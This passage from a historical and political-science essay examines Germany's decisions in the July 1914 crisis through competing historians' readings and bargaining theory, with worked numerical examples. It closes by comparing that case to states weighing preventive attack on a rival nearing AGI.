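| Wait for Russia to mobilise fully | Yes, to put the blame on Russia | Yes, in case Russia backs down | Yes, for both reasons |
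| Declare war on 1 August | Yes, to prevent a settlement | Only because the war plan allows no delay | Only because the war plan allows no delay |

Historians have studied the blank cheque and Germany's wait for Russia to mobilize first at length, but both are consistent with every interpretation compared here. Germany's appeal to Vienna on 30 July most clearly separates Copeland's interpretation from the others. The German declaration of war can do so only if the war plan does not explain its timing.

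### Localisation and the need for speed

Fischer thought localisation was a pretence from the beginning. He wrote that innumerable documents proved Germany knew Russia would never let Austria-Hungary act unopposed in the Balkans. Trachtenberg replied that the documents Fischer cited for this show only that German leaders knew the war might spread.

Röhl agrees with Fischer that Berlin decided in early July on a European war, but he quotes good evidence against this view. According to a diary record of the German leaders' meeting on 5 July, the general view was that the Russians "will not join in" if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Röhl comments that Wilhelm, the Chancellor and the army leadership all agreed on this. Even Geiss, Fischer's follower, wrote in 1965 that the dominant mood in Berlin at first was that Russia would not intervene. On 18 July a Bavarian diplomat reported that Zimmermann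 was counting on Russia's habit of bluffing, since Russians liked to threaten with the sword but not to draw it for others. Similarly, according to *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us*, Riezler wrote in the autumn of 1913 that fear of the devastation made a great war between the alliances practically impossible.

The main evidence that German leaders did not expect the war to stay localised is Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's letter of February 1913, which called it "almost impossible" for Russia to stay inactive. An official in the Foreign Office was still making a similar argument on 2 July 1914. Trachtenberg does not find this evidence conclusive. In 1913 Bethmann Hollweg was trying to hold Vienna back, so he stressed the danger, and the official probably thought that this policy was still in force. Jagow's letter of 18 July to Lichnowsky calls for similar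 caution because it was meant to reassure. The diary record of 5 July deserves more weight than either letter because its writer was not trying to persuade anyone.

The German leaders who met on 5 July expected Russia to stay out only if Austria-Hungary acted quickly, and it did not. Vienna took eighteen days to deliver the ultimatum and another five to declare war. If Berlin was serious about keeping the war local, it should have grown less confident with each passing week and reconsidered its promise of support. Instead, it kept urging Vienna to act. Copeland argues that Germany feared Vienna would back out, because Austria-Hungary wanted a quick local war and had no interest in fighting Russia. That would explain the urging, but so would the simpler possibility that Berlin was trying to rescue a plan that depended on speed. Berlin's failure to reconsider is evidence against the view that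 Bethmann Hollweg was calculating his risks carefully, but it does not show that he wanted a wider war.

### Mediation and the halt at Belgrade

Until 29 July Berlin did little to help mediation. Trachtenberg attributes this to the belief that Russia was bluffing and would allow Austria-Hungary's war if Germany stayed firm. It is unclear how much Russia would have conceded. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador, Friedrich von Pourtalès, that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, and that there must be a way to teach Serbia the lesson it deserved while sparing its sovereign rights. Fischer took this as a sign that Russia would make very large concessions to Vienna. At about the same time, however, Sazonov instructed his ambassador in Paris to reject any French pressure for moderation, because Russia could not modify its attitude. Trachtenberg finds it striking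 that no capital paid much attention to the terms of a settlement. The Germans could have learned what Sazonov would accept only by negotiating with him, which they did not seriously attempt.

This obstruction did Germany little good, whatever its aims. Trachtenberg points out that Berlin could have agreed to talks and then made demands that Britain would find reasonable and Russia would refuse. British Liberals, whose party was in power, had some sympathy for Austria-Hungary. This policy would have improved the chance of keeping Britain neutral if war came, and of splitting the Entente if it did not. British neutrality would have helped a government bent on continental war as much as one that hoped to avoid war. Copeland could answer that Berlin avoided talks because they might succeed, but there would have been little danger of that if the demands were chosen to make Russia refuse. The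 obstruction therefore looks more like bad diplomacy than evidence for any of the three readings.

Wilhelm was the first German leader to propose a way out. On 28 July, after reading the Serbian reply, he suggested that the Austro-Hungarian army occupy Belgrade as a pledge and stop there while the powers negotiated. Bethmann Hollweg passed the idea to Vienna only that evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back. The Chancellor was still protecting the local war against his Emperor's compromise a day before he changed course himself. Trachtenberg's ranking and the calculated risk reading are both consistent with this, since both treat the local war as the preferred outcome.

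On 29 July Berlin learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. It also received a warning from Grey that Britain would probably intervene if a continental war broke out. Grey added that if Berlin accepted mediation, he could obtain every possible satisfaction for Austria-Hungary, because Serbia would have to submit with Russia's consent. At three in the morning on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. He wrote that Germany would not let Vienna drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration".

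Trachtenberg thinks that the Russian partial mobilisation changed Bethmann Hollweg's mind, because it showed that Russia was not bluffing. If the Chancellor was running a calculated risk, Grey's warning should have mattered more, since it threatened him with the war he could not accept. The two pieces of news arrived within hours of each other, so the timing does not show which one changed his mind, but two details suggest that it was Grey's warning. In another telegram of the same night, the Chancellor told Vienna that Britain would be among their enemies and that Germany would then bear the main burden of the fighting. On 30 July a Bavarian diplomat reported that Bethmann Hollweg was still unsure whether the Russian and French measures were a bluff, so the Russian news can hardly have been enough to convince him that the policy had failed.

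Copeland's reply to Trachtenberg does not discuss this appeal. Someone who accepts his ranking would have to treat the appeal as insincere, perhaps meant for the British or for the record. But a government that wanted a continental war would have been foolish to order its ally to accept mediation, since the ally might have obeyed. Berlin also supposedly doubted Vienna's nerve, so a German government that feared peace had strong reason not to press Vienna that night.

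The appeal is still limited evidence, because Bethmann Hollweg made it after more than three weeks of encouraging Austria-Hungary and did not threaten to withdraw the blank cheque. The generals were meanwhile urging Vienna to mobilise against Russia. Trachtenberg grants that the Russian measures made the Chancellor want a settlement that night, but also suggested that Russia was hostile and that it might be better to fight it before it grew stronger. If peace became less valuable to him in this way during the crisis, a single ranking fixed in late June cannot describe his preferences.

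On 31 July Grey went further and offered to support any reasonable German proposal. He would tell France and Russia that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if they refused it. By then Russia had ordered general mobilisation. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, who wrote a standard history of the war's origins, praised the offer and regretted that Grey had not made it six or seven days earlier. Nobody can know how Berlin would have answered it on 24 July. A German refusal then would have been much better evidence for Copeland than Germany's obstruction of vaguer proposals.

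### Waiting for the Russian mobilisation

The German generals pressed for military measures in the last days of July, but the Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, made them wait. Fischer thought that the civilians agreed with the generals about the war and wanted only to let Russia mobilise first, so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves and Britain might stay out. Copeland adds that Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke worked together to hold the army back until news of the Russian mobilisation came. Moltke's letter of February 1913 and the officers' delight on 31 July both show that German leaders were concerned about blame. But Trachtenberg considers this concern normal on the eve of any war, and the French government was equally anxious to let Germany appear the aggressor. The German government would also have waited if it had hoped that Russia would stop short of general mobilisation.

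Russia had begun its preliminary measures early on 26 July and tried to keep them secret. The historian Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976 that German army intelligence knew a good deal about them, more than the published diplomatic documents suggest. Bethmann Hollweg warned Russia on 26 July and again on 29 July. These warnings are some evidence against the view that Berlin was hoping for Russian mobilisation, though he could also have sent them to build a case against Russia.

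Historians also disagree about whether Germany had to fight once Russia mobilised fully. Fischer argued that it did not, and that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg knew it. He quoted Bethmann Hollweg telling the Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia's mobilisation could not be compared with that of the western powers, and that Russia did not want war but Austria-Hungary had driven it to mobilise. Volker Berghahn repeated the quotation in 1973, and Ferguson, relying on Berghahn, wrote several times that Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg had privately accepted the Russian argument.

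Trachtenberg went back to the record of the meeting and found that the Chancellor was talking about the partial mobilisation, because Berlin did not learn of the general one until the next morning. The Chancellor was also summarising, in places almost word for word, what Sazonov had told Pourtalès the day before, and he then objected to it. His own view was quite different. About a week earlier he had said that if Russia mobilised in anger, before any negotiations, the Germans "could hardly sit and talk any longer" and would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. He may have been wrong, and Germany's own war plan left it so little time. But someone with this view would go to war after a Russian general mobilisation whether he wanted war or dreaded it.

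Germany's responses to Russian mobilisation in 1912–13 and July 1914 give little support to the idea that Berlin had been waiting since 1912 for an excuse for war. Copeland argues that Germany did not mobilise in 1912–13, when Russian troops stood ready on the Austro-Hungarian border, because it was not yet ready for war. But Germany did not mobilise in July 1914 either when Russia mobilised only against Austria-Hungary, and Bethmann Hollweg asked Vienna to negotiate. He sent his ultimatum to Russia after it mobilised against Germany as well, which it had not done in the earlier crisis. The comparison is imperfect, because only two days separated the partial mobilisation from the ultimatum, and the generals might soon have secured German mobilisation anyway.

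### The declaration of war on Russia

News of Russia's general mobilisation reached Berlin on the morning of 31 July. That afternoon the government gave Russia twelve hours to back down or face German mobilisation. According to Copeland, Bethmann Hollweg already planned to declare war if Russia refused, but the ultimatum did not mention this and he told none of the senior soldiers except Moltke. The others were outraged when they found out. Germany's armies were going west, so Germany had no military reason to declare war on Russia before it was ready to attack. Bethmann Hollweg said that international law required a declaration before any attack, but three days later Germany invaded neutral Belgium without one. Germany also delayed declaring war on France, which it was going to attack first. On 2 August Bethmann Hollweg wrote to Wilhelm that he hoped the French would attack.

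Copeland concludes that Germany declared war on Russia to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching an agreement. His best evidence is that the German ultimatum did not mention war, since a government that wanted Russia to back down would normally state the full penalty for refusing.

But the war plan offers another explanation for the haste in declaring war on Russia. The plan began with the attack on Liège, so Germany needed a war at once, and the quarrel it could point to was the one with Russia. The other soldiers' anger is some evidence against this explanation, because it suggests that the army as a whole saw no need for a declaration. Moltke, however, was responsible for the timetable and knew of the decision. If he and the Chancellor were thinking of Liège, the haste shows how they meant to fight a war they already regarded as certain, not whether they had wanted one at the beginning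 of July.

Copeland has two further pieces of evidence that Berlin feared peace. One is in the 1923 memoir of George Buchanan, who was the British ambassador in St Petersburg in 1914. Buchanan wrote that a senior German official had let slip on 31 July that his government's only fear was that Russia would back down at the last moment. He had heard this from a representative of a neutral country. The story is plausible, but it is weak evidence because it passed through at least two people before Buchanan published it, nine years later and after a war against Germany.

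On 1 August, after the false report of French neutrality, Moltke complained to the other German leaders that all they needed now was for Russia to back out as well. Müller, a good witness, wrote it down. Moltke said it while explaining that the army would fall into disarray if the deployment stopped, so he was partly complaining that his plan was being wrecked. Even so, the remark would come naturally only to someone who would have regretted peace with Russia. Copeland notes that Müller recorded no objection from the other leaders present, and infers that they either agreed with Moltke or already knew his view. The lack of a recorded objection is weak evidence of agreement, particularly as Wilhelm had just been overjoyed at the thought that France would stay out and had ordered the advance in the west to stop. He was still willing to fight Russia, but he wanted a smaller war than the one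 Moltke had planned.

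## What bargaining theory explains in the German decision

If Bethmann Hollweg backed Vienna because he feared what Russia could demand after 1917, he might first have asked Russia for guarantees. Russia had reason to give them, since a war in 1914 would come before most of its new corps and railways were ready, but nobody tried to negotiate them. Political scientists who study war as a failure of bargaining can explain this, though their explanation only partly fits 1914.

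### Why war is a puzzle

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is expensive. In his example, two people have to divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. The fight is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that leaves each at least $31. If one person is stronger, the acceptable splits shift in that person's favour, but they still exist.

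It is therefore not enough to say that a government expected to gain by fighting, or that Germany saw power moving to Russia. A historian also has to explain why the two sides could not agree on terms that spared both of them the cost. Fearon finds two good answers. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They also cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain, because no authority stands above them to enforce it. (He thinks it rare that a dispute cannot be divided at all. Even then the rivals could draw lots, if each trusted the other to accept the result.)

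A commitment problem arises when a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an invasion. Bethmann Hollweg described a similar fear to Riezler in July 1914.

Fearon's account also partly answers Schuker's objection that Berlin had no evidence of hostile Russian plans. In that account, Germany had reason to mistrust Russia whatever Russia intended in 1914, because a stronger Russia would be tempted to demand more. But how much it would demand, and from whom, still depended on what it wanted.

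### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose Germany and Russia dispute something that yields 1 unit of benefit a year, such as influence in the Balkans. Both value each year's benefit at 0.9 times the previous year's, so all the future benefits together are worth 10. The winner of a war gets all of them. Germany's chance of winning is 0.55 now, and the war would do it *c* units of damage, so war now is worth 5.5 − *c* to Germany.

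Next year Germany's chance of winning falls to 0.35 and stays there, so a war would then be worth 3.5 − *c* to Germany. Russia will be strong enough to push Germany down to that value but no lower, because Germany would fight rather than accept less. The most Russia can offer today is the whole benefit for this year and 3.5 − *c* from next year on. This offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (3.5 − *c*), or 4.15 − 0.9*c*, to Germany.

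If the war costs Germany 2, fighting now is worth 3.5 and the offer only 2.35. At every cost up to 3.5, the offer is worth at least 1 less than fighting now. If the cost is higher still, Germany would rather give up everything next year than fight for it, so peace is worth only the 1 it receives this year. Germany still fights now unless the war costs more than 4.5, almost half the value of the whole dispute.

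The war leaves both countries worse off. If fighting lowers Russia's payoff by 2 as well, Germany can expect 3.5 from the war and Russia 2.5. A permanent division that gave Germany 0.45 a year and Russia 0.55 would be worth 4.5 and 5.5. But once Russia had grown stronger, it could cut Germany's share to 0.15 a year, and Germany would accept that rather than fight. Because Germany knows this in advance, it refuses the division.

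Now suppose that Germany's chance falls by only 0.05 a year. A war next year would be worth 5 − *c*, and Russia's best offer today is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 − *c*), or 5.5 − 0.9*c*. That is more than 5.5 − *c* for any *c* above zero, so peace is possible. Russia can make up for each year's small loss of German power with a generous offer that year. After four years Germany's chance is down to 0.35, the same as after the sudden fall, but there has been no war.

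In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell derives a general condition for cases like these. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so much and so quickly that the rising side's expected payoff from war grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the stake after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, it equals the sum of the two sides' costs of war.

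Powell's condition is harder to meet than the first calculation suggests. That calculation assumed that Russia would demand as much as it could from Germany after the shift, as the rising state does in Fearon's model. Powell instead considers the most that a rising state could credibly leave its rival, which is everything except what it could win by fighting. If *r* is Russia's cost of war, today's best offer rises to 4.15 + 0.9*r*, and Germany has to fight only if *c* + 0.9*r* is less than 1.35. If war costs each side 1, a tenth of the value of the dispute, a deal is possible. Whether a sudden shift leads to war therefore depends partly on how much the declining state expects its rival to demand afterward.

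### What Russia would have had to promise

Fearon himself applies the argument to 1914. To remove the German and Austro-Hungarian motive for an early war, Russia would have had to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. He calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". The deal would have been hard to monitor, and once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy. Russia would therefore have had reason to pursue one even if it did not want to conquer Austria-Hungary.

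This would explain why nobody proposed such a treaty, but the records would look the same if leaders had never thought of one. Bethmann Hollweg told Riezler on 20 July that he hoped for an understanding with Russia, so he evidently did not believe that all Russian promises were worthless. He seems to have thought that Russia would make a useful promise only after a diplomatic defeat over Serbia.

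Fearon also notes that a rising state can avoid being attacked by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength. Russia could have offered to slow the building of its strategic railways. Germany could have checked this more easily than restraint in the Balkans, because new track is hard to hide and takes years to lay. But France was paying for the lines so that Russia could attack before Germany had beaten the French army. Slowing them would have left France exposed to the German war plan, so Germany would have had to promise to give up that plan in return, and it could not easily have made that promise believable either.

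The local war that Berlin wanted can be seen as a concession of this kind. If Russia had let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia, it could not easily have reversed this in 1917, because Germany's ally would have been stronger and Russia's partners might have doubted its word. For the same reasons, conceding was dangerous for Russia. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it thought he would use them to press for more.

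Fearon thinks the preventive motive made Berlin much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept the ultimatum to Serbia. The other cause, in his view, was private information. On 21 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because Russia would have said the same even if it meant to back down. Jagow had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

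Germany also hid information. Bethmann Hollweg did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it supported Vienna and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that, as a result, Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, because a government that intends to give way would hesitate to take the risk. But by the time Russia mobilised, it was much harder for either side to back down.

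The commitment problem and the incentive to bluff explain different parts of the decision. Bethmann Hollweg had reason to accept a higher chance that a local war would spread because Russia could not guarantee its future conduct. On this account, he took that risk knowingly but misjudged how large it was because everyone had reason to bluff.

### Whether three years counts as fast

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy ties the strength of the motive to several things, including how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. German leaders expected to end up far behind, and Moltke was certain of a later war. The speed of the expected decline is harder to judge. The Great Programme and the railways were to take effect over about three years, and the example can be adjusted for that. The table assumes,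 as before, that Russia takes all it can after each fall.

| Fall in Germany's chance of winning | Value of Russia's best offer today | Germany prefers war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 in one year | 4.15 − 0.9*c*, while *c* is below 3.5 | if the war costs it less than 4.5 |
| 0.20 in three equal yearly steps | 5.35 − 0.9*c* | if the war costs it less than 1.5 |
| 0.05 a year | 5.5 − 0.9*c* | never |

The same total loss of power is much less dangerous when it takes three years. Under Powell's more generous assumption, there would be room for a deal even if war cost Germany only a quarter of one year's benefit. Both Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg said that a general war would be ruinous. If they meant this, the cost of war was high, and a three-year decline should not have been enough to make them fight. However, the model measures cost relative to the value of what is in dispute, so a leader who believed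 that Germany's survival as a great power was at stake could consider the cost of even a terrible war fairly low.

Real power also does not shift in equal steps. A railway line adds little until it is finished, and the German war plan had something like a threshold, because it depended on beating France before the Russian army arrived in strength. Small gains in Russian speed could matter little for years until one more wrecked the plan. If the General Staff expected that to happen in 1917, Germany could have waited until 1915 or 1916 and lost little. A purely preventive argument for fighting in July 1914 needs a reason why 1915 would have been too late.

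Power was shifting much faster in the last week of July. Powell shows that an advantage in striking first leads to war in the same way as a long-term decline, because a government that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by 0.10 and being attacked lowers it by the same amount, no division of the stake removes both sides' incentive to attack when war would destroy less than a sixth of the stake's value. Moltke's complaint on 29 July that Germany's position was getting worse every day fits this argument.

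Fearon doubts that the advantage of moving first explains the outbreak on its own. European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis, and saw political disadvantages in doing so. He thinks the advantage narrowed the range of acceptable terms, so relatively few threatening moves were enough to commit both sides to war.

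Powell adds that a state may attack even when power is not shifting, because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of indefinitely deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Germany's quarrels over army spending somewhat resemble this case, but Moltke complained that the government would not pay for enough soldiers, which is different from wanting a war to end the spending.

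### Belief in the offensive

In these examples, Germany's chance of winning means the chance German leaders believed they had. Stephen Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that they and leaders elsewhere misunderstood how wars were won. Modern rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a growing advantage, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. European armies still taught that the attacker would win quickly.

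Some of the reasoning was very poor. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that better firearms helped the attack. If two thousand men attacked one thousand, and each man fired once a minute, the attackers would fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fired ten times a minute, the difference would be ten thousand. Foch left out that the attackers would be walking across open ground while the defenders lay behind cover.

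Van Evera's main point about 1914 is that the belief that attack was easy made small changes in strength look dangerous. If attack is easy, a modest gain in troops or speed lets a state conquer much more territory, so its neighbours see a wide "window" closing and are more tempted to act before it shuts. In the worked example, the same Russian railways could lower Germany's estimated chance of winning by 0.05 if its leaders trusted their defences, and by 0.20 if they did not. Bethmann Hollweg reportedly wondered whether to plant new trees at Hohenfinow, near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. If the report is accurate, he feared conquest as well as a bad peace.

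Van Evera overstates German confidence, at least for the General Staff. He relies on remarks such as the Kaiser's promise to departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. Moltke was far from sure of victory. But one can believe attack is the only hope without expecting it to be easy, and Moltke's plan depended on quick success whatever he privately thought of its chances.

Fearon objects on theoretical grounds to blaming war on offensive advantages in general. The commitment problem arises if a state is more likely to win when it attacks than when it defends. If new weapons only make both total victory and total defeat more likely, leaders who care most about survival should find war less attractive. German leaders could have drawn that conclusion from Moltke's pessimism, but their war plan did not allow them to begin a war cautiously.

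### Everyone's favourite year

Jack Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) examines why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, which he considers a limit to what bargaining theory can explain. If power was moving from Germany to Russia, Germany had reason to fight early, but Russia and France had an equally strong reason to wait. In the worked example, Russia offers everything it can in the first year because time is on its side. Yet some French generals were optimistic about fighting in 1914, and the Russian government risked a war three years before its army was due to be ready.

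One possible explanation for the war is that each side expected to win, but Moltke was not confident, and confidence alone does not explain why 1914 seemed better than 1916. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, so no split can satisfy them both. Attack-first war plans could encourage such confidence on both sides, and Good Authority, a political science website, also blames them for encouraging the idea that a preventive war might be a way out.

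Snyder's own answer, according to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, is that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations. Worries about allies can resolve much of the contradiction. With only two sides, a fall in one's chances would mean a rise in the other's, but there were several governments, each with its own fears. France could lose influence even as its alliance grew stronger, because Russia might not help France once it no longer needed French help. A war that began in the Balkans would involve Russia from the start, which suited France, as well as Austria-Hungary, which suited Germany.

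It is harder to see how conditions at home made war in 1914 attractive to the German Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. Powell shows that a ruling group may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve its chances of staying in power. But Bethmann Hollweg expected a war to strengthen the Social Democrats.

Some scholars doubt that there is a puzzle. Levy answered Snyder in an exchange called *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (2015). In Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg finds many parallels among German, French and Russian thinking about a preventive war, but Copeland and Schuker consider them superficial. Copeland argues that France and Russia preferred peace and prepared to fight only because they believed, correctly in his view, that Germany was about to start a war. Schuker says that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who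 had much less power there than in Germany.

If Copeland and Schuker are right, France and Russia did not really choose to fight in 1914, and the shift in power explains more of the German decision than Snyder allows. But Copeland and Schuker still have to explain why Russia was the first great power to order general mobilisation, when by the logic of the commitment problem it should have been the most conciliatory power in Europe until 1917.

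## How 1914 does and does not resemble a state watching a rival near AGI

A government that saw a foreign rival about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might try to stop it by force. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Since 2025, researchers, many of them at the American policy institute RAND, have studied this possibility, usually for the United States and China. They reason mostly from bargaining theory and the history of nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, uses Japan in 1941 as his example of a desperate state and does not mention July 1914. The comparisons with Germany below are inferences from the German evidence unless they are attributed to a named researcher.

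### The state in Germany's position

Germany in 1914 was strong but expected to weaken relative to Russia. In an AGI race, this description could fit a great power that is level with its rival, or a little behind, and expects the rival to reach AGI first. It could also fit a state that already has AGI and expects its rival to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two findings, but the second now concerns "preventive attacks", a wider category than preventive war. In an essay in *The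 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller counts as preventive any attack meant to weaken a rival ahead of a possible conflict, even one that falls well short of war.

Germany's army could mobilise faster than Russia's, a temporary advantage like that of a state with an AGI monopoly. But a state with a monopoly would be far ahead, whereas Moltke told Jagow in May 1914 only that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. In that respect Germany was closer to a state that is level with its rival and fears the next few years. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it, which is some support for Burdette and Demelash's low estimate.

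A state that is behind in AI also has an option that Germany lacked. Mueller thinks that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans win the race, expecting to put AGI to better use afterwards. They would then want to learn from American research and would have little reason to attack it. Germany could not copy Russia's population or its distances, and knowing the Russian railway plans in detail did not help it to match them. China's position may be weaker than this suggests, however. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China has less computing power, so it might not keep up even with the same AI models. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.)

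### Beliefs about a closing window

Mueller mainly argues that peace depends less on the speed of AI progress than on what leaders believe about it. A government might attack because it thought AGI was about to give a rival overwhelming power, even if AGI would not have done so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) makes the same point about foreign perceptions of American AI. The German decision fits this well. The Russian army of 1917 would probably have been a serious but not overwhelming opponent, and the German war plan may already have been unworkable in 1914. Bethmann Hollweg nevertheless accepted the General Staff's forecast.

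The later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and how inevitable they think a conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger, which is close to what Bethmann Hollweg feared. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes this version at length in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

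In Berlin in 1914, most of these variables favoured war. German leaders expected a large shift in power towards Russia, Moltke was certain that war would come, and the military told the Chancellor that Germany could still win. The only strong reason to hold back was the destruction war would bring. Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg both expected a ruinous war, but this stopped neither of them. If a leader is certain that war will come, its expected destruction becomes a reason to fight at the best moment rather than to avoid fighting.

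The German government depended, as the American government does, on forecasts from people who stood to gain if it believed them. In Germany the forecast came from the General Staff, which wanted more soldiers and whose chief wanted an early war. Mueller advises a country that leads the AGI race not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival is insecure, but he doubts that the American government could do much to prevent overselling, because companies and individuals have a louder voice and talk up AGI to encourage investment. The German estimates were easier to check, since anyone with the figures could work out how many trains a double-track line could carry in a day.

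Nobody can do a similar calculation for AGI. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AGI would probably bring military advantages but is uncertain exactly what they would be. Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, warns in Kreps and colleagues against filling this gap with imagination. He argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once. Racing to build it first would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He therefore begins with what AGI could not do. For example, it could not predict a decision that a general made by tossing a coin in private, or forecast whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because it would lack the necessary information.

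As Clark says, telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems obviously right, but the leaders who are most convinced are also the most likely to consider a preventive attack. Today's leaders may not be convinced. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Berlin had sceptics too. Warburg and Ballin told Wilhelm, and Jagow told Moltke, that time was on Germany's side, but by July the government was disregarding their argument.

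### A known date and an unknown one

German planners knew roughly when the danger they feared would arrive. Most of the new Russian railways and troops were due by about 1917, so Moltke could tell Jagow that Germany had two or three years left.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive span more than two decades. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that AGI could arrive in the early to mid-2030s, and Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of this spread comes from differing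 definitions, since the institute's experts were forecasting a system better than most top professionals at nearly every job that is not mainly physical.

Even a government with excellent spies might not know when to worry about a rival nearing AGI. Delaney argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the danger depends on the gap between the two countries' abilities, so a country that stayed only slightly behind would be in little danger. Russia could not have hidden 5,000 kilometres of railway, but Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress towards AGI precisely. An August 2025 article in *AI Frontiers* raises this difficulty as an objection to any scheme in which each country must watch the other's progress.

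A government can be more impatient when it does not know the date of a danger than when it does, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that another year of peace is worth 1 to a state, that it would lose 10 if its rival got AGI first, and that preventive action would bring the same losses and work equally well next year. If the state is sure that the danger is three years away, it loses nothing by waiting a year. If it thinks the rival has a one in five chance of succeeding each year, waiting a year gains it 1 but brings an expected loss of 2, so it acts now, even though the average time until the rival succeeds is five years. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is 0.5 and it waits.

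Knowing the timetable of Russia's military buildup ought to have made Germany more patient, since going to war in 1915 would have served it nearly as well as in 1914. A state that knows when its rival will become too strong might still strike just before then, but governments have time in which alliances, leaders or fears may change.

The calculation assumes that leaders believe in the danger and are unsure only when it will arrive. If they doubt the danger itself, uncertainty may make them more cautious, because a war does great harm and the threat may not exist. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice in Spanish and English of a paper on AGI and international instability, mentions that uncertainty about AGI might either make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

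Sarah Kreps argues (Kreps et al.) that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when each side could misjudge the other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage disagrees because competition already leads companies to neglect safety, and he thinks the consequences will grow worse as AI becomes more capable. The German case is mixed evidence for Kreps. Berlin misjudged whether Russia would fight for Serbia, and better information might have prevented the war. But the argument for preventive war was persuasive because Berlin had good information about Russia's railways and recruits. Transparency about a rival's growing strength does not reassure a government that fears how the rival will use it.

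### How much a rival could gain, and for how long

Bethmann Hollweg feared that a stronger Russia would dictate to Germany, and perhaps invade it. But nobody in Berlin thought Russia would become strong enough to rule Europe unopposed. In 1917 Russia would have had six more corps in Europe and faster trains, but Germany would still have been the richer country.

Some writers think AGI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They call the worst use of this advantage "trampling", in which the stronger country threatens another's survival. Clark quotes a similar finding from the later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages,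 especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first country's lead durable.

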